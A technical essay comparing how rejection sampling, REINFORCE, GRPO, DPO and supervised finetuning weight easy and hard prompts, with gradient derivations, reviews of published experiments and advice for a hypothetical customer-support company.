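One rough measure of a prompt's influence under rejection sampling is the number of its answers in the training set. With eight attempts per prompt, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.9 supplies 7.2 correct answers on average and a prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 supplies 0.4, a ratio of 18 to 1. Yao and colleagues point out that sampling equally from every prompt thus biases the accepted answers towards easy prompts.

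The two prompts differ much less in their gradients than in their counts. If every correct answer has the same weight, the easy prompt's factor is 0.09 and the hard prompt's is 0.048, a ratio of less than 2 to 1. Each correct answer to the hard prompt contributes $0.95d$ on average, compared with only $0.1d$ for the easy one. Most of the easy prompt's gradients cancel because together they push the model toward what it already does.

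The cancellation is exact only on average and only for the model that produced the answers. Seven correct replies to "Where is my parcel?" will still nudge the assistant towards their particular wording. If the company makes several passes over the saved answers, the model becomes less like the one that produced them, so the cancellation weakens and the number of answers matters more.

The factors also leave out $d$ itself, which varies from prompt to prompt. Two fault reports can each have one correct diagnosis out of many and the same pass rate, but the assistant's mistakes may all be the same wrong diagnosis on the first and be spread thinly over dozens on the second. If each diagnosis is a single token (the unit of text a model produces at each step), then $d$, measured in the scores the network assigns to the possible tokens, has length $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41, in the first case and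 close to 1 in the second. Longer answers add a gradient for every token, and the network's internal state affects how strongly each one moves the parameters.

A prompt's effect on training depends on the direction of its gradient as well as the size. The gradients from a thousand parcel questions may all point the same way, while the gradient from an unusual fault report points in a different or even opposite direction. Yao and colleagues use both a prompt's acceptance rate and an estimate of its gradient size to decide how many answers to sample for it. Pass rates alone are therefore not enough to work out the effective training distribution.

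### Removing GRPO's standard deviation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that GRPO's division by the standard deviation creates a "question-level difficulty bias". If the model gets a question almost always right or almost always wrong, the standard deviation is small, and dividing by it gives the question more weight. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide. With a verifiable reward, the expected pull is then $p(1-p)d$ again, apart from a factor of $(G-1)/G$ that is the same for every prompt.

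The bias that Liu and colleagues describe is relative to REINFORCE, so it is consistent with the table, in which GRPO pulls hardest on half-solved prompts. In large groups, GRPO multiplies REINFORCE's pull by 4.6 at $p=0.05$, by 2 at $p=0.5$ and by 3.3 at $p=0.9$. This raises the pull of the hard prompt ($p=0.05$) from 19 to 44 per cent of the half-solved prompt's. With eight answers per group, it rises to only about 25 per cent.

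The effect on a whole dataset is similarly modest at ordinary group sizes. Bay and Yearick calculate that, with very large groups, Big-Math problems with pass rates below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent account for 13.9 per cent of the total pull without the division and 24.7 per cent with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3 and 17.0 per cent.

In the same simulation, the average pass rate on the hardest quarter of the prompts reached 0.99 after 150 steps with the division and 0.88 without it. Each of the 6,000 simulated prompts had a single parameter of its own, so $d$ was always 1 and learning one prompt could not affect another. The result confirms the algebra, but a language model shares its parameters across prompts and may behave differently.

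"Bias" is the right word only if the goal is the average pass rate on the training prompts. A company that trained on too few long fault reports might welcome extra weight on them, although GRPO would give the same extra weight to parcel questions that the assistant nearly always answers correctly. Liu and colleagues note that reinforcement learning usually normalises rewards across a whole batch. This divides every prompt's influence by the same number, so the prompts' relative influence doesn't change.

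Dr. GRPO also removes the step in which the original GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length. That step gives a long wrong answer a weaker penalty per token than a short one, and a short correct answer a stronger boost per token than a long one. If the assistant writes long diagnoses for the faults it can't solve, dividing by length further weakens the correction it gets from them.

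### Demonstrations and preference pairs

When supervised finetuning uses an answer $y^*$ written by a member of staff, the update is $s(y^*)$. The algorithm doesn't sample from the model, so the update doesn't depend on whether the assistant would have found a correct answer by itself. A fault report with a pass rate of zero can still give a large gradient, whose size depends on how probable the demonstration already is under the model.

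When exactly one answer is correct, the demonstration's gradient equals $\bar s_+$, so its pull is $(1-p)d$, the same as in rejection sampling with equal weights and unlimited samples. Davis and Recht mention that a developer could in principle do supervised learning by sampling until the model produced the demonstration, though they admit this would be impractical.

The two methods differ when a prompt has many good answers, as most customer messages do. If an assistant already answers every parcel question correctly, rejection sampling on those questions does not push it in any direction on average, but SFT still pushes it towards the phrasing that staff happened to use. Easy prompts can therefore have a lot of influence in SFT even when there is nothing useful left to learn from them.

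DPO learns from pairs, and its weights come from differentiating its loss. Let $y_+$ be the preferred answer and $y_-$ the rejected one, and let $m$ measure how much the model has widened the gap between them since training began:

$$m=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}.$$

The loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, where $\sigma(\cdot)$ with brackets is the logistic function from the reward model and $\beta$ is a constant that the developer chooses. A step that lowers this loss moves the parameters along

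$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big(s(y_+)-s(y_-)\big).$$

At the start the model equals the reference, so $m=0$ and every pair has weight $\beta/2$. The weight falls to $0.12\beta$ when $\beta m$ reaches 2, and rises to $0.88\beta$ if training on other pairs pushes $\beta m$ down to $-2$. DPO therefore gives the most weight to pairs where the model has moved the wrong way or hardly moved, including pairs that staff mislabelled.

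When training uses staff's existing comparisons, a prompt's influence depends on how many pairs it has, how far the model has already separated the two responses in each pair, and how different the gradients of those responses are. The prompt's pass rate and average reward don't affect a pair's weight, so two refusals that would score $-4$ and $-5$ start with the same weight as two diagnoses that would score 2 and 1.

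A prompt's pass rate again affects how much the prompt counts if the developer builds pairs from the model's own answers and uses a program to mark them right or wrong. Two random answers form a usable pair only if exactly one is correct, which happens with probability $2p(1-p)$. The expected first pull is then $\beta p(1-p)d$, which varies with $p$ as it does in REINFORCE. If the developer instead samples eight answers per prompt and takes one pair whenever the group contains both right and wrong answers, the chance of getting a pair is 34 per cent at $p=0.05$, 99 per cent at $p=0.5$ and 57 per cent at $p=0.9$.

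### Why a narrow spread of rewards gives a small gradient

Learned rewards have no natural pass rate, but the standard deviation can play a similar role. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a bound for any reward between $-1$ and 1, learned or verifiable. Let $V$ be the model's expected reward on a prompt and $\mathrm{STD}[r]$ the standard deviation of the reward over its answers. Then

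$$\|\nabla_\theta V\|\le 6L\gamma\,\mathrm{STD}[r]^{2/3},$$

where $L$ is the length of the answers in tokens and $\gamma$ is the greatest sensitivity of the network's output scores to its parameters on that prompt. If the answers all earn nearly the same reward, the gradient must be small, even if that reward is terrible.

The proof splits the answers into those whose rewards lie within some distance $c$ of the average and those further away. By Chebyshev's inequality, the distant answers have a total probability of at most $\mathrm{STD}[r]^2/c^2$, so they contribute at most $4L\gamma\,\mathrm{STD}[r]^2/c^2$ to the gradient. If the remaining answers all had the same reward, they would contribute nothing, because a model can't raise the probability of every answer at once. Their rewards differ by at most $2c$, so they contribute at most $2L\gamma c$. Setting $c=\mathrm{STD}[r]^{2/3}$ makes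 both limits proportional to $\mathrm{STD}[r]^{2/3}$, and their sum is the bound.

A shorter argument gives a tighter bound. Subtracting the average reward as a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient, and no answer's gradient $s(y)$ can be longer than $2L\gamma$. The expected gradient is therefore at most $2L\gamma$ times the average distance of the reward from its mean. That distance is never more than the standard deviation, so the bound is $2L\gamma\,\mathrm{STD}[r]$, without the power of 2/3. For right-or-wrong rewards, the exact pull $p(1-p)d$ shrinks even faster, as the square of the standard deviation. The theorem is important because it is general, not because of its exponent. It gives only an upper limit, so a wide spread of rewards allows a large gradient but doesn't guarantee one.

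The authors extend the theorem to PPO:

$$\|\nabla_\theta V_{\mathrm{PPO}}\|\le 6L\gamma\Big(\mathrm{STD}[r]^{2/3}+\frac{2}{\delta}\,\mathrm{TV}\Big).$$

Here $\delta$ is the clipping limit and TV is the total variation distance between the current model and the one that sampled the batch. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two models assign to any set of answers. At the start of each batch the models are identical, so TV is zero and the bound is the same as the original. It then loosens quickly as the models diverge. With $\delta=0.2$, a distance of 0.01 adds 0.1 inside the brackets, more than the 0.046 that a standard deviation of 0.01 contributes. A version of the theorem for PPO with a KL penalty instead of clipping has the same form.

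Optimisers such as Adam don't solve the problem because they rescale the gradient of a whole batch, so a prompt with a tiny gradient still contributes little compared with the others. Razin and colleagues also show that SFT has no equivalent weakness, since its gradient needn't vanish until its loss is near its minimum.

They work out how much this can slow training in a simple case, a linear classifier that initially gives equal probability to every wrong label for some example. With a reward of 1 for the right label and $-1$ for any other, ascent on the expected reward takes time at least proportional to $1/\mathrm{STD}[r]^2$ to get the example right, while SFT takes time at most proportional to $\ln(1/\mathrm{STD}[r])$.

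The factors from earlier explain the gap. Suppose a prompt has one adjustable score that sets the odds of a correct answer, and its pass rate starts at one in 10,000. If the score rises at speed $p(1-p)$, as under REINFORCE, the pass rate takes about 10,000 units of time to reach one half. It takes about 200 at GRPO's large-group speed and about 10 at the SFT speed of $1-p$. With groups of eight, GRPO would need about 3,800, because the score's speed on very hard prompts is then proportional to $p$.

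### Low rewards with a wide spread

The theorem concerns the spread of the rewards, not their average. The assistant's replies to refund requests may all score below zero, but it can still learn from them if the reward model clearly separates polite, accurate refusals from rude or confused ones. The assistant would learn much less from a prompt whose rewards have a high average but almost no spread.

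Suppose four replies to a refund request score $-5$, $-4.5$, $-3.5$ and $-3$, while four replies to a parcel question score 2.00, 2.01, 2.03 and 2.04. Subtracting each prompt's average changes the refund scores to $-1$, $-0.5$, $0.5$ and $1$, and the parcel scores to $-0.02$, $-0.01$, $0.01$ and $0.02$. REINFORCE with this average as the baseline would therefore give the refund replies 50 times as much weight as the parcel replies, despite their lower average score.

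GRPO gives both prompts the same weights of $-1.26$, $-0.63$, $0.63$ and $1.26$. It subtracts the average score and then divides by the spread, which removes the scale of the scores except for the effect of a tiny constant added to avoid dividing by zero. This helps if the reward model uses a narrower range of scores for some topics. It hurts if the differences between the four parcel replies are only noise, because the noise then counts as much as the real differences between the refund replies. The bound on the gradient of expected reward doesn't rule this out, because GRPO follows a rescaled gradient. Dr. GRPO omits the division, which would restore the 50-to-1 ratio. The case for omitting it may therefore be stronger for learned rewards than for verifiable ones, depending on whether small differences in score usually reflect real differences in quality.

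### Filtering across prompts or within them

Rejection sampling with a learned reward needs a rule for which answers to keep. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) filters them by score. According to *Beyond Human Data* (2023), which adapts the method, ReST keeps every prompt-answer pair whose reward exceeds a threshold, and raises the threshold in successive rounds. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, any threshold between 0 and 1 keeps exactly the correct answers.

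With graded rewards, a single threshold can remove nearly all the refund requests. Suppose scores for the refund replies average $-4$ and scores for the fault diagnoses average 1, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 0 keeps about 84 per cent of the diagnoses and about three refund replies in 100,000. It removes the best refusals along with the worst, and raising it in later rounds would widen the gap.

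Ranking answers within each prompt avoids this. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) keeps only the answer with the highest learned reward for each prompt, so every prompt supplies one example however low its scores are. The paper also considers a global version, which would sample one answer for each of many prompts and keep the highest-scoring fraction of the batch. The global version would need fewer samples for each example kept, but the paper mainly ranks within prompts because its reward model had learned from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, which made comparisons across prompts "meaningless".

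Dong and colleagues tested how sensitive RAFT was to errors in the reward. In one run they chose each prompt with a probability of 20 per cent, shifted the scores of all the answers to each chosen prompt by the same amount, and added random noise. They report that RAFT still performed well, while PPO learned much more slowly from noisy rewards and ended with a lower true reward. We would expect RAFT to cope with the shift, since adding the same amount to every answer's score can't change which answer to a prompt ranks first. They present the test only as initial evidence, and it used one 7-billion-parameter model.

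Ranking within prompts has its own weakness, because the best answer may still be bad. If all eight diagnoses of a fault are wrong, RAFT trains the assistant on the least bad of them. With a right-or-wrong reward, choosing an arbitrary answer when all eight fail would lower the average pull at $p=0.05$ from $0.32d$ to $0.29d$, since a wrong answer's gradient points slightly away from the correct ones. The average reduction is small, but about two thirds of the examples for that prompt would be wrong, and repeated passes over them could do more damage.

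*ReST-RL* (2025), a method for reasoning tasks, drops prompts whose rewards have a standard deviation below one threshold or whose highest reward is below another. The first filter removes prompts that would have had little effect on training under REINFORCE anyway. The second would be risky for the support company, because it could remove refund requests whose scores vary widely and from which the model could still learn a lot. The company could instead rank answers within each prompt, then ask staff to check the top-ranked answers for the lowest-scoring kinds of request. If the top-ranked refusals are sound, the prompts should stay in. If the top-ranked diagnoses are wrong, the company needs better answers to those prompts before it finetunes on them.

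## Whether to keep, drop or rebalance hard prompts

The router company could train on its hard fault reports as they come, leave them out, or change how much they count. Published results seem to conflict. In one experiment, supervised finetuning on hard examples made a model much worse at recognising unfamiliar pictures. In another, the hardest tenth of a set of maths problems was the best tenth to train on. The experiments differ in their definition of hard, where the training answers came from, and how often the model produced new ones. All of them used fixed labels or answers that a program could check, rather than a reward learned from human preferences.

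### Rejection sampling with fresh answers

Xiong and colleagues compared algorithms on about 860,000 maths problems, using a checker that gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. At each iteration they drew 1,024 problems and sampled four answers to each from the current model. Their version of RAFT finetuned the model only on the correct answers. RAFT++ adds two techniques from PPO, correcting for the difference between the model being trained and the one that produced the batch, and clipping large changes. The scores below are average accuracies on three maths benchmarks.

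| Algorithm | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| REINFORCE without all-right or all-wrong groups | 56.4 | 28.5 |

The algebra in the last section predicts a close result. When the answers are fresh and every correct one has the same weight, rejection sampling has the same expected pull on a prompt as REINFORCE, $p(1-p)d$. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to training only on correct answers, which quickly concentrated the model's probability on fewer solutions, so it explored less. When they raised the upper clipping limit for the LLaMA model, its answers stayed more varied and RAFT++ did better late in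 training.

Plain REINFORCE did worse, probably because of how it treats hard prompts. The version in this experiment has no baseline, so when all four answers to a problem are wrong, the update makes all four less likely and has no correct answer to reinforce. For a problem with a pass rate of 0.05, this happens 81 per cent of the time. In tests on the LLaMA model, removing the groups in which every answer was wrong raised the training reward considerably. Removing the groups in which every answer was right had little effect, as did dividing by the standard deviation.

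Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's main advantage over REINFORCE is that it discards all-wrong prompts. If so, one of their variants, which subtracts each prompt's mean reward, should have performed about as well as GRPO, because it also ignores all-wrong groups. But it didn't improve on plain REINFORCE's reward, and it drifted further from the starting model. All-wrong groups probably do harm REINFORCE, though the experiment doesn't show how much of GRPO's lead comes from discarding them.

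### Hard examples with outside labels

SFT on labels can pull a model towards answers it never gives by itself. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, tested this on vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. They used 100 pictures from each of 100 categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and sampled eight answers from the model for each picture. They called a picture easy if all eight answers were right, hard if all eight were wrong, and medium otherwise. They finetuned a separate copy of the model on each difficulty level, using the same number of pictures each time and ImageNet's labels as the answers.

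The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the 7-billion-parameter model. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of the objects, and ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that tend to fool image classifiers.

| Training pictures | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | +0.96 | +2.05 | +1.03 |
| Medium | +7.26 | +1.35 | +1.36 |
| Hard | +7.08 | −14.07 | −6.20 |

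Training on hard pictures was as useful as training on medium ones for ordinary ImageNet photographs, but it badly hurt results on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. The 3-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, except that medium pictures also lowered its ImageNet-R score by 1.38 points. Hard examples did much less damage on a second task, finding the object that a phrase describes, where they lowered the larger model's score by about one point on one unfamiliar test set and raised it by 0.4 on the other.

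Accuracy on ImageNet-R fell by 3.74 points when hard pictures made up only 5 per cent of an otherwise easy and medium training set. Hard pictures also produced much larger gradients than the others. This agrees with the SFT factor from the last section, which is $(1-p)d$ when there is one correct answer and is largest when the model always fails. Lu and colleagues suggest that these large updates may make the model overfit to noisy or ambiguous examples. The checker also accepted only the exact label, so some pictures may have been counted as hard because the model recognised them but gave them another name.

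Lu and colleagues propose dropping the hard examples before SFT. They compared this with SFT and GRPO on the whole dataset, running each for 600 steps.

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | ImageNet | Average of four unfamiliar test sets |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on everything | 93.7 | 57.6 |
| GRPO on everything | 90.8 | 59.5 |
| SFT on medium examples | 92.2 | 60.4 |
| SFT on easy and medium examples | 91.4 | 61.1 |

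The paper gives the last average as 62.1, but the four scores it reports average 61.1, so the lead over GRPO is 1.6 points rather than 2.6. Filtered SFT was also three to five times faster than GRPO, including the time spent sorting the examples. The main experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. When Lu and colleagues instead trained all the parameters of the smaller model, GRPO did better on ImageNet-R, scoring 50.6 against 45.0 for SFT on medium examples.

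Dropping hard examples lowered the score on ImageNet, where the pictures resemble those in training, by 2.3 points. The router company would therefore benefit from dropping them only if enough of its deployment inputs are unlike those in training.

### The same 100 prompts under two algorithms

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, tested whether rejection sampling could match GRPO when both used the same prompts and checker. Qwen3-4B-Base had to start from a range of whole numbers, apply several filters and transformations, and report a result such as the median. Problems were easy if the model solved them at least six times in eight before training, hard if it solved them at most once, and medium otherwise.

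The three training sets were 100 easy problems, 100 problems of mixed difficulty, and a "curated" set of the 73 mixed problems that the model solved in one to seven of eight attempts. GRPO ran for 300 steps, each with eight new answers to each of eight problems, for a total of 19,200 answers. For rejection sampling, Chaudhry sampled 192 answers per problem from the untrained model, then finetuned it on the correct ones for several passes. Rejection sampling therefore also used 19,200 answers on each of the easy and mixed sets.

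The design made it hard for GRPO to outperform rejection sampling by accident. Chaudhry recorded the main predictions and success criterion before training, and tried nine combinations of settings for rejection sampling on each training set but only one for GRPO. The table gives accuracy on 300 new problems, averaged over three runs. The untrained model scored 67.3 per cent.

| Training problems | Rejection sampling | GRPO | GRPO's lead |
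|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 points |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 points |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 points |

Most of GRPO's improvement was on hard problems. On the 100 hard test problems, the untrained model scored 29 per cent, and models trained with rejection sampling scored between 23 and 30. GRPO raised the score to 41 per cent after training on easy problems, 53 on curated ones and 58 on mixed ones. GRPO made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. With 64 attempts per problem, the untrained model solved 98 of the first 100 test problems, slightly more than the GRPO models did.

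Rejection sampling kept 7,961 correct answers from the mixed set for training, but only 595 of them (7.5 per cent) came from hard prompts, which made up 34 per cent of the set. Counting answers, however, exaggerates the difference between the algorithms at the start of training. The numbers of kept answers imply that the untrained model's pass rates were roughly 72 per cent on easy prompts, 44 per cent on medium and 9 per cent on hard. If we give every prompt its tier's average pass rate and assume $d$ is the same size for all of them, hard prompts account for about 16 per cent of the first pull under rejection sampling and 19 per cent under GRPO.

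The algorithms then diverge because GRPO keeps sampling new answers during training. Once the model gets all eight answers to a problem right, that problem no longer contributes to the update. On the mixed set, the share of groups with identical rewards rose from 26–29 per cent in the first 25 steps to 61–70 per cent in the last 25. By then, the gradient came only from problems the model still got partly wrong. Rejection sampling reused the same saved answers for four passes, so 92.5 per cent of the answers it trained on were still to easy and medium problems.

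Chaudhry expected curation to recover most of GRPO's lead, because the curated prompts are the ones that would give GRPO a gradient at the start. Instead, rejection sampling scored 2.7 points lower on the curated set than on the full mixed set. Curation clearly didn't help, but the difference is too small to show that it hurts, since testing the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points.

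This may be because curation discarded the rare correct answers that rejection sampling lacked. It removed 20 hard problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, but in the larger sample of 192 attempts, the model answered at least 15 of them correctly at least once.

Chaudhry also ran three rounds of rejection sampling on the curated problems, each time sampling from the latest model. This closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap, or about 30 per cent. Fresh answers may account for less than that, because the three-round version also trained on more answers and took more steps. The remaining 7.7 points could come from GRPO's use of wrong answers, its 300 refreshes instead of three, its higher learning rate or its larger number of samples, which the experiment doesn't separate.

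The limit on answer length complicates the comparison. Training and testing both cut answers off at 4,352 tokens and marked unfinished ones wrong. GRPO models wrote longer answers, and the models trained with GRPO on the mixed and curated sets hit the limit on about 8 per cent of test problems, compared with 2 or 3 per cent for rejection sampling. GRPO still leads by 6.0 to 7.8 points if we count every unfinished GRPO answer as wrong and every unfinished rejection-sampling answer as right. But on a separate set of larger problems with more steps, between 20 and 55 per cent of GRPO's answers were unfinished, and Chaudhry draws no conclusion from those results.

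This is a careful experiment on a narrow question. It covers one synthetic task and one model, with three runs per condition, and the three rejection-sampling runs used the same set of sampled answers. Rejection sampling also barely improved on the untrained model, so the result may reflect the weakness of this rejection-sampling recipe as much as the strength of GRPO.

### Easy, mixed and hard prompt sets under GRPO

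The counting task comes from *Learning from Less*, in which Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026) trained a related model, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO on three kinds of generated problem. They classed a problem as easy if at least two thirds of ten other models solved it, and as hard if at most a third did. They report that mixed-difficulty training sets were up to five times as efficient as easy ones. That figure comes from the counting task, where training on 100 mixed problems gave the same accuracy (44.2 per cent) as training on 500 easy ones.

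Other results from the same task make the figure look unreliable. With 500 problems the order reversed, and the easy set gave 44.2 per cent against 35.5 for the mixed one. The run on 100 easy problems became unstable and finished at 21.9 per cent, below the untrained model's 31.3. Each condition had only one run, and the number of training steps was fixed, so the model trained less on each problem in a larger set. The paper's text also gives higher accuracies for the mixed sets than its results table does. In Chaudhry's repeat with three runs, mixed problems beat easy ones by 4.4 points under GRPO, but the runs on easy problems varied too much for the difference to meet the criterion set in advance. Under rejection sampling, mixed problems had a 3.7-point advantage, which met the criterion.

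On a second task, questions about graphs, training on easy sets worked slightly better than training on mixed ones at every size. Bauer and colleagues attribute this to a limit of 2,048 tokens per response. In training on mixed sets, between 67 and 73 per cent of responses contained no answer the checker could read, often because the model had reached the limit. The algorithm treats a problem as hard when this happens, even if the model could solve it with a longer response.

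In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) trained models with GRPO on only the hardest tenth of the prompts, measured by how often the starting model solved them in five or ten attempts. On grade-school maths problems, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 34.2 percentage points, compared with 29.5 for a random tenth, 26.7 for a tenth of medium difficulty and 3.5 for the easiest tenth.

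The model could still solve some of the hard prompts that Pikus and colleagues used. During training on the hardest tenth, 34 per cent of steps had both right and wrong answers in the group, compared with 4 per cent for the easiest tenth. Lu and colleagues would have classed many of these prompts as medium. The advantage over random selection was modest, and it shrank to one point for Llama-3.1-8B, which was weaker to begin with and had more to learn from every subset. Pikus and colleagues base their claim that training on hard prompts generalises best to much harder problems on a test of 15 competition questions, of which the hard-trained model solved six and the starting model five.

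### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears once we look at what each study means by a hard prompt and what the model learned from.

| Study | Meaning of "hard" | Answers used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | All four answers wrong | The model's own, sampled anew at each iteration |
| Lu and colleagues | All eight answers wrong | Labels from the dataset (SFT) |
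| Chaudhry | At most one answer in eight right | The model's own, sampled once, three times or at every step |
| Bauer and colleagues | At most a third of ten other models right | The model's own, sampled at every step |
| Pikus and colleagues | The lowest tenth by success rate | The model's own, sampled at every step |

A prompt that the model never solves can do harm if training on an outside label pushes the model towards an answer it would not have given. The same prompt has no effect under GRPO or rejection sampling, because the model's samples include no correct answer to learn from. If the model solves a prompt one time in ten, however, it can already produce the correct answer, and the studies that trained on such prompts with GRPO generally found them valuable.

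Whether an outside answer does harm may depend on its form. Lu and colleagues also trained on visual maths and science questions, using reasoning written out by a larger model instead of one-word labels. For the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT on all these answers, including those to hard questions, averaged 53.9 per cent over six benchmarks, slightly better than GRPO at 53.1 and rejection sampling at 53.2. SFT on the medium questions alone reached 55.3. The full set perhaps did better than GRPO because the model can learn something reusable from a worked solution, whereas a bare label mostly just gives it the answer.

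Repeated sampling probably explains part of the disagreement between Xiong and colleagues and Chaudhry. The factors for the first update apply only to fresh answers. RAFT++ sampled new answers at every iteration and nearly matched GRPO. Chaudhry's main version of rejection sampling used one batch of answers from the untrained model and fell well behind, though two more batches reduced the gap. Nobody has yet tested rejection sampling with new answers at every step on the same 100 prompts.

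The number of prompts may also matter. At 1,024 problems per iteration, a model can train for 100 iterations on a collection of 860,000 without repeating a problem. In Chaudhry's experiment, GRPO used each of 100 problems about 24 times but generated new answers each time. Rejection sampling trained the model on the same answers repeatedly, which makes their wording easier to memorise.

Reinforcement learning can work well with few prompts. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), four selected problems improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B as much as a set of about 1,200 did. However, a smaller model that had already learned to reason gained noticeably less from a handful of problems than from the full set. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) covers training sets of 8 to 2,048 problems and attributes the differences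 between models largely to how much of the subject their pretraining covered. A result from 100 counting problems therefore may not hold for another model, even with the same number of prompts.

### Is the advantage only data filtering?

Xiong and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both attribute GRPO's strength to the prompts it ignores. If they are right, another algorithm should do as well when its developers remove those prompts. Some evidence supports this. REINFORCE caught up with GRPO once it skipped the uniform groups, and SFT on medium-difficulty pictures did slightly better than GRPO on unfamiliar test sets.

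But SFT did better still with the easy pictures put back, although GRPO gets no gradient from pictures the model always labels correctly. So imitating GRPO's filter was not the best policy, even in the experiment designed to support the theory. SFT gained most from removing the labels for pictures it always got wrong.

Filtering can explain why GRPO beats an algorithm that learns from all-wrong prompts, but it is a weaker explanation for GRPO's lead over rejection sampling, which already does most of the same filtering. Rejection sampling can't train on a prompt without a correct answer, and its updates from easy prompts largely cancel out while the answers are recent samples from the model. When Chaudhry applied the rest of the filter by hand, GRPO kept its whole lead, so filtering doesn't explain why it beat rejection sampling on identical prompts.

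The wrong answers that rejection sampling throws away may explain the rest. *NFT* (2025) presents a supervised method that also learns from them. In maths experiments with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, the method significantly outperformed finetuning on correct answers alone and matched or beat GRPO.

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that GRPO is itself a filtered form of supervised finetuning. Because the reward arrives only at the end and every token gets an equal share of it, they say, the update reduces to raising the probability of correct answers and lowering that of wrong ones, with suitable weights. In their experiments, a supervised method of this kind performed about as well as GRPO. But that method still samples from the current model and learns from both correct and wrong answers, so the result gives no reason to expect the same performance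 from finetuning on a saved file of correct answers.

Wrong answers can't be essential everywhere, though, because RAFT++ came within 0.2 points of GRPO on one model and 0.8 on the other without training on them. They may matter more later in training, as the model's answers become less varied, which would fit with GRPO overtaking RAFT++ late. On present evidence, filtering is one part of GRPO's advantage, and fresh samples and wrong answers are probably the others. How much each contributes seems to depend on the task and the length of training.

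### What the company should do

If the company uses GRPO with a checker, it should keep the hard fault reports in the training set. Removing reports whose answers all get the same score saves computing time but probably won't improve the assistant, since Chaudhry's GRPO models did about equally well on the mixed and curated sets. Before labelling a report hopeless, the company should check how many answers hit the length limit, because a long diagnosis cut off before its conclusion needs more room. If the company uses REINFORCE without a baseline for each prompt, it should skip groups in which every answer is wrong. GRPO with a learned reward also trains on these groups, because the scores almost never tie, unless staff or a trusted judge mark them to be skipped.

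If staff write the answers and the company uses SFT, the reports that the assistant fails every time are the most suspect. Staff should check those answers for errors and ambiguity, then train once with them and once without, and compare the results on both routine and unfamiliar messages. The company should not drop these reports permanently by default, because long fault reports were already too rare among its training prompts and deleting the hardest ones would make them even rarer.

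For rejection sampling, the company should sample new answers from the current model in every round and keep any correct answer to a hard report, even if the first eight attempts all failed. It should also try capping the number of answers it keeps per prompt, which might narrow the gap with GRPO. Chaudhry suggests this cap but didn't test it.

With a cap of 16 answers per problem in the counting experiment, the 66 easy and medium problems would supply at most 1,056 answers. Five problems had no correct answer, and if those were all hard, the other 29 hard problems could supply up to 464. The hard share would rise from 7.5 per cent to as much as 31 per cent. With enough attempts per prompt, a cap gives every solved prompt nearly equal weight. Equal weighting multiplies $d$ by $1-p$, which favours hard prompts more than GRPO does.

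The cap has drawbacks. In this example, it would shrink the training set from 7,961 answers to about 1,500, so the model would see each answer more often if training lasted as long as before. Correct answers to hard prompts are also more likely to be lucky guesses, and a cap gives those answers more influence. For example, an assistant might name the right fault after nonsensical reasoning. Staff could at least read the answers from the hardest reports before training on them, since there are only 16 per report.

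## Learning from prompts the model almost always fails

Keeping every correct answer to a hard fault report helps only if the assistant has produced one. For some reports, dozens of attempts will produce no correct answer, so the assistant can't learn from those reports through GRPO or rejection sampling. The company could show the assistant good answers before reinforcement learning starts, sample more answers to the hard reports, replace those reports with others, offer hints or partial credit, or penalise some wrong answers more than others. None of the experiments on these methods used rewards learned from people's preferences, and most involved mathematics problems with checkable answers.

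### Showing the model good answers first

Razin and colleagues proved that an input gives a small gradient when the rewards for the model's answers vary little, and they measured how often this happens. They used GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, with the small pretrained models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets had many inputs whose sampled answers all earned about the same low reward. In NarrativeQA, for example, the pretrained model often continued the passage instead of answering the question about it. PPO changed the rewards for such inputs much less than for others, while SFT improved both kinds more evenly.

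Razin and colleagues tested whether PPO failed on these inputs only because it never happened to sample a good answer. They built classification tasks with so few possible labels that they could compute the exact gradient without sampling. Reinforcement learning still made very little progress on examples whose correct label the model had learned not to give, while SFT learned those examples quickly.

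Running SFT before PPO solved much of the problem. On NarrativeQA, PPO alone reached an average training reward of 0.10, and PPO after SFT reached 0.54. Raising the learning rate, sampling more varied answers and adding a bonus for varied output were also tried, but none of them raised the reward above 0.10. A smaller SFT stage, with demonstrations for 1 per cent of the inputs and 40 per cent of the usual steps, was enough for PPO to reach 96 per cent of the reward it reached after full SFT.

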